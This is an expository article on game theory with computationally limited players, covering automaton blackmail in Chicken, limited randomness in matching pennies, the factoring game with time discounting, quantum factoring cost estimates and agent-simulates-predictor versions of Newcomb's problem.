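Having a dominant strategy sounds like an advantage, but it tells the weaker player exactly how the opponent will respond to any machine. The weaker player can then pick the machine whose best reply suits it. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The game of Chicken illustrates it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

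| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Machine swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Machine goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The machine's payoff comes first in each cell. Suppose the weaker player chooses a single-state machine that always goes straight. The unbounded player soon works this out. It gets 0 per round if it also goes straight and 1 if it swerves, so it swerves, and the machine gets 4.

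In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine that always defects gets only 1 point per round, but a machine with seven states can do much better. It repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third, as long as the opponent cooperates every time. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects for four rounds and then starts again. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. If it defects, the best it can average is about 1.83, or 11 points every six rounds. So it cooperates, and the machine averages 3.33, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

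In a zero-sum game, this kind of extortion is impossible, because the opponent's best reply to any machine is also the worst reply for that machine. Gilboa and Samet show that the unbounded player can drive the payoff of any finite automaton, connected or not, down to its security level in the long run. For a deterministic machine in matching pennies, that level is −1, below the 0 that fair coin tosses would guarantee.

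### Who adapts to whom

In the Chicken example, the weaker player benefits because it cannot switch machines once play begins. If it could switch after a few crashes, it would have less influence over the opponent's choices. The weaker player must also predict how the opponent will respond. The model allows this because it limits only the machine, so the weaker player may be just as good at planning as the stronger one.

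The order in which the players adapt matters as much. If the unbounded player could first convince the weaker player that it would always go straight, the weaker player would do best to choose a machine that swerves, and the payoffs would be reversed. The pair of strategies in which the strong player always goes straight and the machine always swerves is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Gilboa and Samet argue against this equilibrium on the grounds that always going straight is not a dominant strategy, since it earns 0 against a machine that does the same. Their argument is good for a player who doesn't know which machine it faces, but it is less persuasive if the weaker player is still choosing its machine and can see what the opponent has decided.

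The unbounded player could easily follow the one-state strategy itself, but it can't convince the other player that it will keep doing so when adapting would bring a better result. Its extra computing power hurts it only because the other player can count on it to use that power. Similarly, a chooser who can simulate the predictor may do worse in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone else has already predicted.

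### Opponents with limits on time and space

Gilboa and Samet's stronger player has no limits, but a player who is only somewhat stronger than its opponent may be unable to find its best reply. Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, study this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players have limited running time or storage. If one player uses a polynomial-time strategy, deciding whether any reply can earn at least a given total is NP-complete. They prove this by encoding a logical formula in the strategy so that, roughly, the opponent earns that total only if its moves spell out values that satisfy the formula. A player strong enough to solve these problems can in turn pose harder ones, and this pattern continues through a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP.

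For players with limited storage, finding the best reply is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Chen and Tang also study how large this reply must be, counting both its working memory and the description of its rule. If a standard conjecture holds, no fixed multiple of the original strategy's size is always enough.

A weaker player can therefore protect itself with a strategy that is hard to respond to well. Blackmail, however, requires a strategy that is easy to understand, since an opponent won't meet a demand it can't work out. The one-state machine in Chicken is effective partly because any opponent can understand it.

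Chen and Tang find that computing limits both create and destroy Nash equilibria. A pair of strategies can become an equilibrium when the limits stop a player from running a program that would have exploited the other player. An equilibrium disappears if one of its strategies needs more computation than the limits allow. Raising the limits can also have either effect, so an agreement that is stable between two slow players may become unstable when both get faster computers.

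Fortnow and Whang show that in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a polynomial-time strategy can hold every computer program to an average payoff of at most 2.5, however long that program takes over its moves. The player gets more time per move as the game goes on, so it can return to certain early rounds and run every possible program, in turn, on their positions. When a program reproduces the move that the opponent made, the player defects for about as long as the whole game has lasted so far. The strategy eventually catches any opponent that is a computer program, and does so repeatedly. An opponent whose strategy no computer could carry out would avoid the punishment and average 4. Because each punishment lasts about as long as everything before it, the result has little bearing on games that people could actually finish.

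### A public signal that only one player can use

Players with unequal memory can also form different beliefs from the same signal. Kreps and Gavrilovich (2018), in *Games with Symmetric Incomplete Information and Asymmetric Computational Resources*, consider a zero-sum game in which neither player knows which of several payoff tables applies. A public signal encodes which table applies, but each player chooses an automaton to read it and sees only the automaton's output. They construct a signal from which the player with the much larger automaton learns the true table, while the other player's beliefs barely change.

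This can happen even with a simpler signal. Suppose the signal consists of two random 40-bit strings, one after the other, and the true table depends on whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. A machine that can store the whole first string while it reads the second can work out the answer. A machine with 1,024 states can remember at most ten bits of information about the first string, and even with the best choice of ten bits, it does almost no better than guessing at random.

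Here the weaker player lacks facts because it lacks computing power, though the first section treated the two as distinct. An outsider who saw only the two players' beliefs would conclude that one of them had received a private tip. Sending the weaker player another copy of the signal after the game wouldn't help unless it also got a larger automaton. Kreps and Gavrilovich show that, for a class of random signals of fixed length, only a negligible fraction would let the weaker player revise its beliefs significantly if its automaton is small enough compared with the length.

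### Players short of random bits

The weaker player's defence in Ben-Porath's theorem depends on coin tosses made before the game. A machine that can toss coins during play can leave the stronger player with no best strategy. Fortnow and Whang describe such a machine for matching pennies. The longer the opponent waits before playing heads, the closer its average gets to a win in every round, but if it never plays heads, it loses every round.

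In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) treat random bits as the scarce resource. A player needs $n$ random bits to play $n$ rounds of matching pennies safely. They prove that if a player has only $(1-\gamma)n$ random bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least $\gamma$ per round on average. A player with 80 random bits for 100 rounds can expect to lose at least 20 units to such an opponent.

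The opponent begins by listing the $2^{80}$ sequences of moves that the 80 bits could produce. (If the player reacts to its opponent, the list contains strategies instead.) In each round, the opponent bets on the most common next move among the remaining possibilities, then crosses out those that turn out wrong. If the possibilities split evenly between the two moves, it expects to win nothing but learns one bit about the player's tosses. It wins a full unit but learns nothing if they all give the same move. For any split, the expected winnings and expected information add up to at least 1. With a three-to-one split, for example, they are 0.5 and about 0.81. Over 100 rounds the total is at least 100, and there are only 80 bits to learn, so the opponent's expected winnings are at least 20. The player can keep its expected loss to exactly 20 by tossing for the first 80 rounds and losing the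 other 20.

This attack requires counting an exponential number of possibilities in every round. If both players must run in polynomial time, a small number of random bits can be enough, because the player can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into a longer sequence that the opponent can't exploit. Budinich and Fortnow show that approximate equilibria using as few as $n^{\delta}$ random bits over $n$ rounds, for any $\delta > 0$, exist if and only if one-way functions exist. For a million rounds and $\delta = 1/2$, that is 1,000 random bits.

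Computing time can also make up for missing randomness. Under a stronger assumption about which problems are hard, a player with only about $\log n$ random bits can compete evenly with an opponent if it can run for longer than the opponent's fixed polynomial time limit. The player uses the extra time to run a pseudorandom generator whose output the opponent is too slow to distinguish from random bits.

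Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the need for randomness to every two-player zero-sum game in which an equilibrium requires it. They measure a player's randomness by its entropy, the average uncertainty in its choices, without assuming a fixed number of coin tosses. They show that if one-way functions don't exist, a polynomial-time player can exploit any opponent whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It learns to predict the opponent by gradually reconstructing the few random bits behind the opponent's moves. They leave open how much a polynomial-time player can win, since the advantage their proof guarantees may be much smaller than the $\gamma$ per round available to a computationally unlimited player.

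Some non-zero-sum games need far less randomness. If every player has some equilibrium of the single-round game that gives it more than the others could force it down to, a fixed number of random bits is enough for an equilibrium of the repeated game, however many rounds there are. The players can follow a predictable sequence of moves for most of the game, because anyone who exploited it would lose the better equilibrium at the end.

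## The factoring game, where computing time reduces the payoff

A player who stretches a few random bits into many is safe only while the opponent lacks the computing power to tell them from truly random bits. The factoring game, which Eli Ben-Sasson, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced in 2006, relies entirely on this kind of protection. Alice names a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Otherwise, Alice wins.

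In standard game theory Bob always wins, because he can try every possible divisor. In practice Alice would win by multiplying two large primes and sending him the product. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009), Fortnow and Santhanam looked for a natural version of the game in which Alice wins if factoring is hard and Bob wins if it is easy.

Other games also have winning strategies that take too much computation to find. In Hex, two players take turns to claim hexagons on a board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could open with any move and then follow that strategy, because an extra hexagon never does harm. The proof doesn't show which moves win. Bodwin and Grossman's *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) shows that for a broad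 class of games to which Nash's argument applies, finding a winning first move is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### A price for every step

In Fortnow and Santhanam's model, Alice and Bob each choose a probabilistic Turing machine, a Turing machine that can toss coins. Alice's machine writes a number, and Bob's machine reads it and writes an answer. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, but both payoffs shrink with computing time. If Alice's machine takes $t$ steps, she keeps a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of her payoff. If Bob's machine takes $t$ steps, he keeps $(1-\delta)^t$ of his. Bob's computing time doesn't reduce Alice's payoff, since she can do something else while he works.

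Unlike Benthall and Chuang's players, Bob has no hard limit on his computation, but if he computed for a century, he would have almost nothing left to gain. Gradual discounting also avoids the sudden cutoff of a deadline. If Bob had exactly 100 seconds, an answer after 101 would be worthless, whereas in this model the extra second reduces his payoff only slightly unless he is very impatient.

The two rates can differ because one player is more patient or because one has a faster computer. Fortnow and Santhanam give an example in which every payoff halves after one second. One player's computer performs $10^6$ operations a second and the other's performs $10^{12}$, so their discount rates per step are about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$. Both players are equally patient, but the one with the faster computer can take a million times as many steps for the same loss of payoff.

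If Alice has the slower machine, these rates fit the rule $\delta = \varepsilon^c$ with $c = 2$. Fortnow and Santhanam use this rule, with $c$ fixed, in their main results. They chose it to match a standard assumption in cryptography, that a code-breaker's machine is at most polynomially faster than the code-maker's. The same rates also fit other rules, such as $\delta = \varepsilon/10^6$, and the choice of rule matters as computers improve. If Alice's machine becomes a thousand times faster, Bob's becomes a million times faster under the first rule but only a thousand times faster under the second, which leaves his lead unchanged.

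The rates also determine how large a problem the players will face. After $1/\varepsilon$ steps Alice has 37 per cent of her payoff left, so writing a number with many more than $1/\varepsilon$ bits would leave her with little. Bob can take about $1/\delta = (1/\varepsilon)^c$ steps before his payoff falls by the same proportion. If Alice's number has $n = 1/\varepsilon$ bits, Bob therefore has roughly $n^c$ steps to factor it, a polynomial time limit that comes from the players' own preferences.

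### Who wins

Computers keep getting faster, so Fortnow and Santhanam ask what happens as both rates approach zero. Suppose Alice uses program $M$ and Bob uses program $N$. The pair is a uniform equilibrium if neither player could switch to another program and keep a lasting advantage in this limit. For Alice, with $u_A$ as her expected payoff, this means that every alternative program $M'$ satisfies

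$$\liminf_{\varepsilon,\delta\to 0}\,\bigl[u_A(M,N)-u_A(M',N)\bigr]\geq 0,$$

and Bob's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. Each program receives the two rates as input, so one fixed program can behave differently as computers improve.

Suppose first that factoring is easy on average, meaning that for any linear-time method Alice uses to draw numbers, some polynomial-time algorithm factors nearly all the numbers drawn. Then, if $c$ is large enough, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every uniform equilibrium. To get more than 1, Alice would have to win with numbers of at most about $1/\varepsilon$ bits, because a longer one would leave her with no more than 0.74 even if she won. But Bob could use the polynomial-time algorithm to factor numbers that short in far fewer than $1/\delta$ steps, so he would switch to it and get almost 2.

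Suppose that Alice can draw, in linear time, numbers that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor with more than a vanishing chance of success. Then for every $c \geq 1$ there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. She sends a number with somewhat fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ bits, and he gives up at once. Bob could do better only with a program that often finds the factors quickly, because a correct answer that takes many times $1/\delta$ steps earns him almost nothing. The assumption rules out such a program. Alice can therefore win even if Bob's computer is faster by any fixed power.

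In the example with halving payoffs, Bob gets 1 for giving up immediately and 2, halved for each second he takes, for a correct answer. He does better by factoring only if he can do it in less than a second. Alice can write down a random 50,000-bit number in about 50,000 steps, which reduces her payoff by less than 5 per cent. Nobody knows how to factor more than a tiny share of such numbers in a year.

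Even if factoring is hard, the game can have an equilibrium that favours Bob. Suppose his program tries all possible divisors of whatever number it receives, however long that takes. Alice then gains nothing from sending a difficult number, so she may as well send 2, which Bob factors immediately. His threat to factor harder numbers deters her, and he never has to carry it out. Fortnow and Santhanam reply that Alice moves first and can steer the game to the equilibrium she prefers. This is reasonable, since Bob would do better to give up if he received a 50,000-bit number. But they leave open how to define an equilibrium that rules out such threats.

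### Answers worked out in advance

Fortnow and Santhanam also consider a strong uniform equilibrium, which must hold even if a player can write a new program for each pair of discount rates. If Bob's rate shrinks faster than Alice's, Bob wins in every such equilibrium, even if factoring is hard. For any $\varepsilon$, he can use a program containing a table of the factors of every number Alice can send without losing too much of her payoff to computing time. He only has to read her number to find the right entry, and the few steps this takes barely reduce his payoff.

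A table for numbers of up to 2,048 bits would have more than $10^{616}$ entries. In the model, Bob's payoff falls with his program's running time, but not with its size or the work of filling in the table. Dima and Jamroga's attacker, who may have a separate program for each game, benefits from the same omission. Fortnow and Santhanam suggest allowing only programs whose size is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Alice can then win again, unless circuits of polynomial size can factor a fixed fraction of all numbers.

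A moderate amount of advance work can still be decisive if many targets have something in common. In 2015, the researchers behind the Logjam attack studied a way of agreeing on encryption keys that relies on discrete logarithms, a problem related to factoring. After a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, they could solve any instance that used that prime in about a minute. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) cites their scan of the internet's top million domains, in which about 8.4 per cent accepted keys of this size and two primes covered 92 per cent of the vulnerable servers. Alice avoids this danger by drawing a new number at random.

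In *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, Orton (2021) studies how well randomness protects a player from an opponent who prepares. Before a game such as chess, a player can analyse positions for much longer than the clock allows and memorise the moves. Each memorised position carries a small penalty. The player only needs to memorise enough to reach a clear advantage, because they can then finish the game with ordinary play.

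One memorised line is enough against an opponent who always replies the same way. If the opponent chooses evenly between two moves on each of ten turns, there are 1,024 lines to cover, and with twenty turns about a million. Orton proves that a store whose size grows exponentially with the entropy of these lines is sufficient. So when both players prepare, a strategy can do well in equilibrium only if it is random enough. Players with unlimited computing power could find a best move in every chess position and would not need to randomise.

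Orton tested the idea on the chess program Stockfish. Both sides had 10 milliseconds a move, but one could also use stored moves that Stockfish had chosen with 50 milliseconds each. The other side picked between its two best moves, and a setting $r$ controlled how random the choice was. At $r = 100$, it would choose the better move about 73 per cent of the time if that move was worth one pawn more than the alternative. Preparation worked very well when $r$ was small. As $r$ rose, preparation worked less well and needed more stored positions, until at about $r = 100$ the other side lost as much by playing weaker moves as it gained by being unpredictable.

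White gained more from preparation than Black, partly because Black moves second and has more variations to memorise. Orton kept the experiment small to save computing time, and the turning point might well be different for a player who prepared for hours.

### Naming the largest integer

In the factoring game, Alice can make the problem harder faster than Bob can add computing power. In the Largest Integer game, each player instead names a whole number. Whoever names the larger number wins 100, and each player gets 50 if they tie. Under standard theory, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player who isn't winning outright can always name a larger number.

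Fortnow and Santhanam's discounting reduces the payoff as players spend time writing digits, which gives the game a uniform equilibrium. If the equilibrium has to hold however the two discount rates approach zero, both players end up with nothing, because each spends so long writing a huge number that the prize is worthless by the time either could win it.

The result changes if one player is known to be much stronger. At the same rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$, a stronger player who writes a number with a billion digits loses about 0.1 per cent of the prize. The weaker player would need at least a billion steps to match it, which would leave about $10^{-434}$ of the prize. The weaker player therefore has no reason to compete, and the stronger one gets about 99.9.

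A much smaller lead would be almost as effective. If the stronger player's computer were only a thousand times faster, it would lose 1 per cent of the prize by producing ten million digits, while a weaker player who matched them would be left with a payoff of less than 0.01. A constant factor of this size barely affects who can factor a large number, but it is almost decisive in the Largest Integer game, where the task is simple and the outcome depends only on who can do more of it without losing too much of the prize.

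### Other ways to charge for computation

In Fortnow and Santhanam's game, time is the only computing resource that affects the payoff, while Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, let almost any feature of the computation affect it. Their players also choose Turing machines, but a payoff can depend on a machine's running time, memory, program length or the random bits it uses. It can also depend on the other players' machines, so a player may care only about being faster than a rival.

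In Halpern and Pass's opening example, a player receives a random odd number and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. As the number gets longer, the cost of computing the answer eventually exceeds the extra dollar that a correct answer pays over declining. A player with cheaper computation would keep answering for longer numbers than one who works by hand. They assume that players know in advance how much using each machine will reduce their payoff, and that choosing the best machine doesn't reduce it. In later work on decision theory, Halpern and colleagues drop the first assumption and let an agent be unsure how long a program will run and whether its answer will be right.

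Fixed deductions for computation can leave a game without any equilibrium. Suppose that in rock, paper, scissors a player loses 1 from their payoff for using a fixed move and 2 for randomising. No player will randomise, because the best move in any mixture earns at least as much as the mixture and has a smaller deduction. But if both use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no deduction. Fortnow and Santhanam's model avoids this problem for finite games, because the payoff lost by running any simple program approaches zero as the discount rates approach zero.

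*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) uses hard limits on computing to show how such a limit can have the same effect as not knowing a fact. Player 1 secretly puts a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, and Player 2 then names 0 or 1. Player 1 can open the envelope or destroy it. She wins 1 from Player 2 if she opens it and the bits differ, and otherwise loses 1. Opening it is never worse for her than destroying it, so the game amounts to matching pennies, and each player's expected payoff in equilibrium is 0.

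Players without an envelope can use a commitment scheme. Player 1 sends a coded message that fixes her bit, and later sends a key that proves which bit it was. Assuming that such schemes exist, a polynomial-time Player 2 can't extract the bit from the message, just as he couldn't see it inside a sealed envelope. A Player 2 with exponential time could break the code and win every time, which would raise his expected payoff from 0 to 1.

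Halpern and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the coded version, as long as both players run in polynomial time. The proof has to ignore gains that shrink faster than any inverse polynomial as the code gets longer. Otherwise Player 2 might have no best program, because he could always do slightly better by spending a little longer trying to break the code. If Player 1 makes her message with poor random numbers, even a polynomial-time opponent may be able to read it.

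### A faster machine or a different kind of machine

Alice wins only if factoring is hard for Bob's machine. There is good evidence that it is hard for ordinary computers. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored an 829-bit number from a well-known list of challenges, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. By the usual formula for the best known method, a thousand times as much computing would factor a number of only about 1,090 bits. A number of 2,048 bits, a common key length in RSA encryption, would take over a hundred billion times as much computing as the 829-bit number did.

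Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. It stores data in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and can perform operations that, as far as anyone knows, ordinary hardware can't perform efficiently. If Bob had a quantum computer, the assumption that his machine is at most polynomially faster than Alice's would no longer hold, and the argument for the case where factoring is easy would apply to him instead.

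Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine would need many of them for each reliable one. Estimates of how many it would take to break a 2,048-bit RSA key have fallen quickly. MIT Technology Review's *How a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA encryption in 8 hours* cites a 2015 estimate of a billion, and Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney lowered the number to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes this as a twentieth of the 2019 number. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts the requirement at fewer than 100,000 qubits, with an expected running time of a month.

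Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the Californian company Oratomic brought the minimum down to 10,000 qubits in March 2026. A machine that small would be slow. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take seven months even with 26,000 qubits.

Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops the "cat qubits" in their design. The researchers assume that a qubit can go about 100 years without a bit flip, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The company has so far reached an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If bit flips came about once an hour, the design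 would need around 45,000 qubits, while the best existing processors have only hundreds.

Bob would win with this hypothetical machine because it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer, even though it runs more slowly. Over the 3.14 days it would perform about 7 billion of its most resource-intensive logic operations, or some 27,000 a second. A laptop performs billions of operations a second but would need very roughly $10^{31}$ of them to factor the same number.

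Changing the kind of machine, unlike changing an ordinary computer's speed, can reverse which of two problems is harder. Cryptographers rate the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin relies on as stronger than a 2,048-bit RSA key, and the best known attack on the curve takes exponential time on ordinary computers. But the curve is easier than the RSA key for a quantum computer to break, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 cat qubits could do it in an hour.

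Bob also has to be patient enough to use a quantum computer. If his payoff halved every second, an answer after three days would be practically worthless, but a secret that took ten years to lose half its value would lose less than a tenth of 1 per cent in that time. Alice's best response is to stop relying on factoring. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that any one-way function could replace factoring in the game, and Pappalardo and colleagues recommend moving immediately to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, combined with existing methods during the transition.

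## Newcomb's problem when the chooser can simulate the predictor

A faster computer never hurts Bob in the factoring game, but in one version of Newcomb's problem it costs its owner almost a million dollars.

In the ordinary problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor called Omega has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

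| | Omega expected one box | Omega expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both. But if Omega is right 90 per cent of the time, agents who take one box average $900,000, while agents who take both average $101,000.

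Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, without taking account of what it has observed. It judges each policy by what would happen if its algorithm produced that policy everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. If Omega predicts by running the agent's program, a UDT agent takes one box, because the simulated program will then have taken one box too.

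*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmail case in which an agent does better by choosing its policy first. A blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he releases it only if he is sure that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because paying is cheaper than refusing. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he releases the virus. An agent that chooses its policy first will choose to refuse, so he doesn't release it.

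### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Gary Drescher posed the harder version in April 2010. In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, he credits Dai and others with earlier examples of the same difficulty. In this version, Omega reasons without simulating the agent, knowing only that the agent follows UDT and has an enormous computer. The agent can simulate Omega in full.

The agent runs the simulation and learns what Omega predicted. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both whatever the simulation shows. Omega can follow this argument without a large computer, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The simulation correctly shows an empty box, Omega's prediction is also correct, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

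The policy that defeats the blackmailer doesn't help here. UDT tells the agent to set aside its observations, but the agent worked out the prediction from facts it already had instead of observing it, much as the owner of the faster computer worked out the key to the encrypted file.

In an earlier example, two agents that both follow UDT play a prisoner's dilemma. The first must decide within $10^{100}$ steps, and the second has vastly more time. The second can simulate the first to the end, and once it knows the first agent's move, it does better by defecting. The first can foresee this without simulating anything, so it also defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 1 instead of 3.

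### The same argument as a search for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev devised a formal model in which Omega and the agent both decide by searching for mathematical proofs. They use two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, and ZFC is a stronger set of axioms, about sets, that suffices for nearly all of mathematics. Both can prove facts about computer programs, because a program and the record of its run can be encoded as numbers. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove even that ZFC is consistent (free of contradictions).

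Omega looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both. It fills the opaque box if it finds the first and leaves the box empty otherwise. The agent looks for a proof that one of its two actions would lead to $1,001,000. Failing that, it looks for a proof that one of them would lead to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or both boxes if it finds none.

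| | Omega searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In both cases, the agent with the stronger axioms has the shorter search. The results rest on a lemma about programs that answer 1 or 2 and have a short ZFC proof that they finish within *N* steps. For any such program, ZFC has a short proof that the program answers 1 exactly when PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program answers 1, then it does, because PA is sound. If the program answers 1, a step-by-step record of its run serves as a PA proof of that. This proof may be very long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists, which takes roughly as many symbols as there are digits in *N*.

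In the first case, the agent can't follow Omega's search to the end, but the lemma lets it prove quickly that Omega will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box, so taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent never finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both, Omega would find a proof of this, and the payoff would be $1,000, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same reasoning rules out the other misleading proofs. If *N* is large enough, the agent takes one box, and PA can prove this by tracing the agent's run, so Omega finds the proof and fills the box.

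In the second case, the lemma applies to Omega, whose search now has a limit. PA can prove what Omega does by tracing the search. If Omega fills the opaque box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If Omega leaves it empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, again for taking both. This argument is short enough in ZFC for Omega to find, so Omega proves that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty.

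No real computer could run the agent in the second case, because it would have to finish an endless search before giving up on $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein accept this for their version of the agent because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gets the same two results with halting oracles, imaginary devices that report whether a program ever stops. A finite limit on the agent's search should also be enough for the second result if it is high enough for the agent to trace Omega's search to the end.

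### Splitting ten dollars

The loss can also occur in games without boxes. In another game from Soares and Fallenstein, a person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9, expecting it to foresee her number and choose its best response. The agent simulates her, proves that writing 1 will earn it $1 and any higher number will earn it nothing, and writes 1. Nine is the most she can safely ask for. If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

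This is the Nash demand game, which also appears in *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a tale about a population whose richer members leave more descendants. Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, including 5 and 5. The person can safely choose 9 because the agent can predict her, just as the automaton in Chicken can safely go straight because its opponent is flexible. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but a participant in Chris Leong's online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* couldn't find it in the work they cite and claimed to have been the first to propose it.

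Proof-based UDT can't make itself an agent that always writes 5, even though nobody would then gain by writing 9. It picks the action with the best payoff it can prove, and by the time it chooses, it can prove that the person has written 9. Even an agent that did always write 5 would need the person to know it. If she believed it would give way, she would write 9 and both would get nothing.

### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

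One defence of the agent is that it chose correctly but was unlucky in its predictor, because Omega's prediction follows from a fixed calculation that the agent can carry out. On this view, Omega might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Drescher grants that the prediction doesn't depend on the choice in UDT's sense of "depend". He doubts that this is the right sense for making decisions, and points out that appealing to UDT's own definition can't settle the question.

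The right sense is hard to define because it requires asking what would happen if a program returned something it doesn't return. In ordinary logic, "if the program returns X, then Y" is true whenever the program doesn't return X. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always answers "low", in a setting where "high" would pay 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. A proof search for the program's best answer may select "medium", because it can prove that the program never answers "medium", and therefore that if the program answers "medium", it gets 3.

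The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a close relative of UDT called functional decision theory, asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Such agents are possible, and Omega would fill the box for any whose choice it could prove. Under that supposition, one-boxing looks better even to an agent with a huge computer. But the agent would have to ignore its own proof that the box is empty, and the suggestion doesn't explain when the agent should do that.

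A more technical defence is that the agent in the second case reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that Omega's proofs are right. Perhaps such an agent ought to take both boxes.

Stronger axioms wouldn't make Omega fill the box, though. Suppose the agent uses a sound system that can prove ZFC sound, and can still trace Omega's search to the end. If Omega had filled the box, the agent could prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and would take both. It couldn't take one box because of a proof that doing so leads to $1,001,000, since that conclusion would be false and its system is sound. But Omega fills the box only after proving in ZFC that the agent will take one box, so ZFC would have a false theorem. If ZFC is sound, Omega must therefore leave the box empty for every agent of this type. The agent in the first case succeeded because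 it could trust Omega's system and also couldn't finish Omega's search before choosing.

### Deciding before computing

The agent loses because it lets its choice depend on the simulation. The size of its computer doesn't seem to be the cause, since an agent can always leave part of a large computer unused. In the second case, a program that always takes one box gets the million, because ZFC can prove in a few lines what it will do. A program that first simulates Omega and then takes one box regardless of the result also gets the million, provided Omega can prove that the program will ignore the result.

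This reply correctly identifies the cause of the loss, but an agent also needs a rule for when to stop computing. In another of Dai's puzzles, Omega simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ steps and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box within that time. The real agent has $10^{200}$ steps. It only needs to decide early to take one box, but if it uses all its time to look for the best choice, the simulated agent will miss Omega's deadline.

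Dai proposed a revised theory, UDT2, in which an agent considers which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. The agent would regularly interrupt its calculations to ask what would happen if it became a given program at that moment. In the prisoner's dilemma with unequal computing time, both agents could turn into a program that cooperates only if the other agent makes the same change before a deadline. The slower agent would change first, and the faster one could then prove that the slower one would defect unless they both changed.

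UDT2 needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements the agent hasn't yet proved, because the agent must choose before finishing the relevant proofs. Dai wasn't satisfied with the theory and left open how to formulate it precisely.

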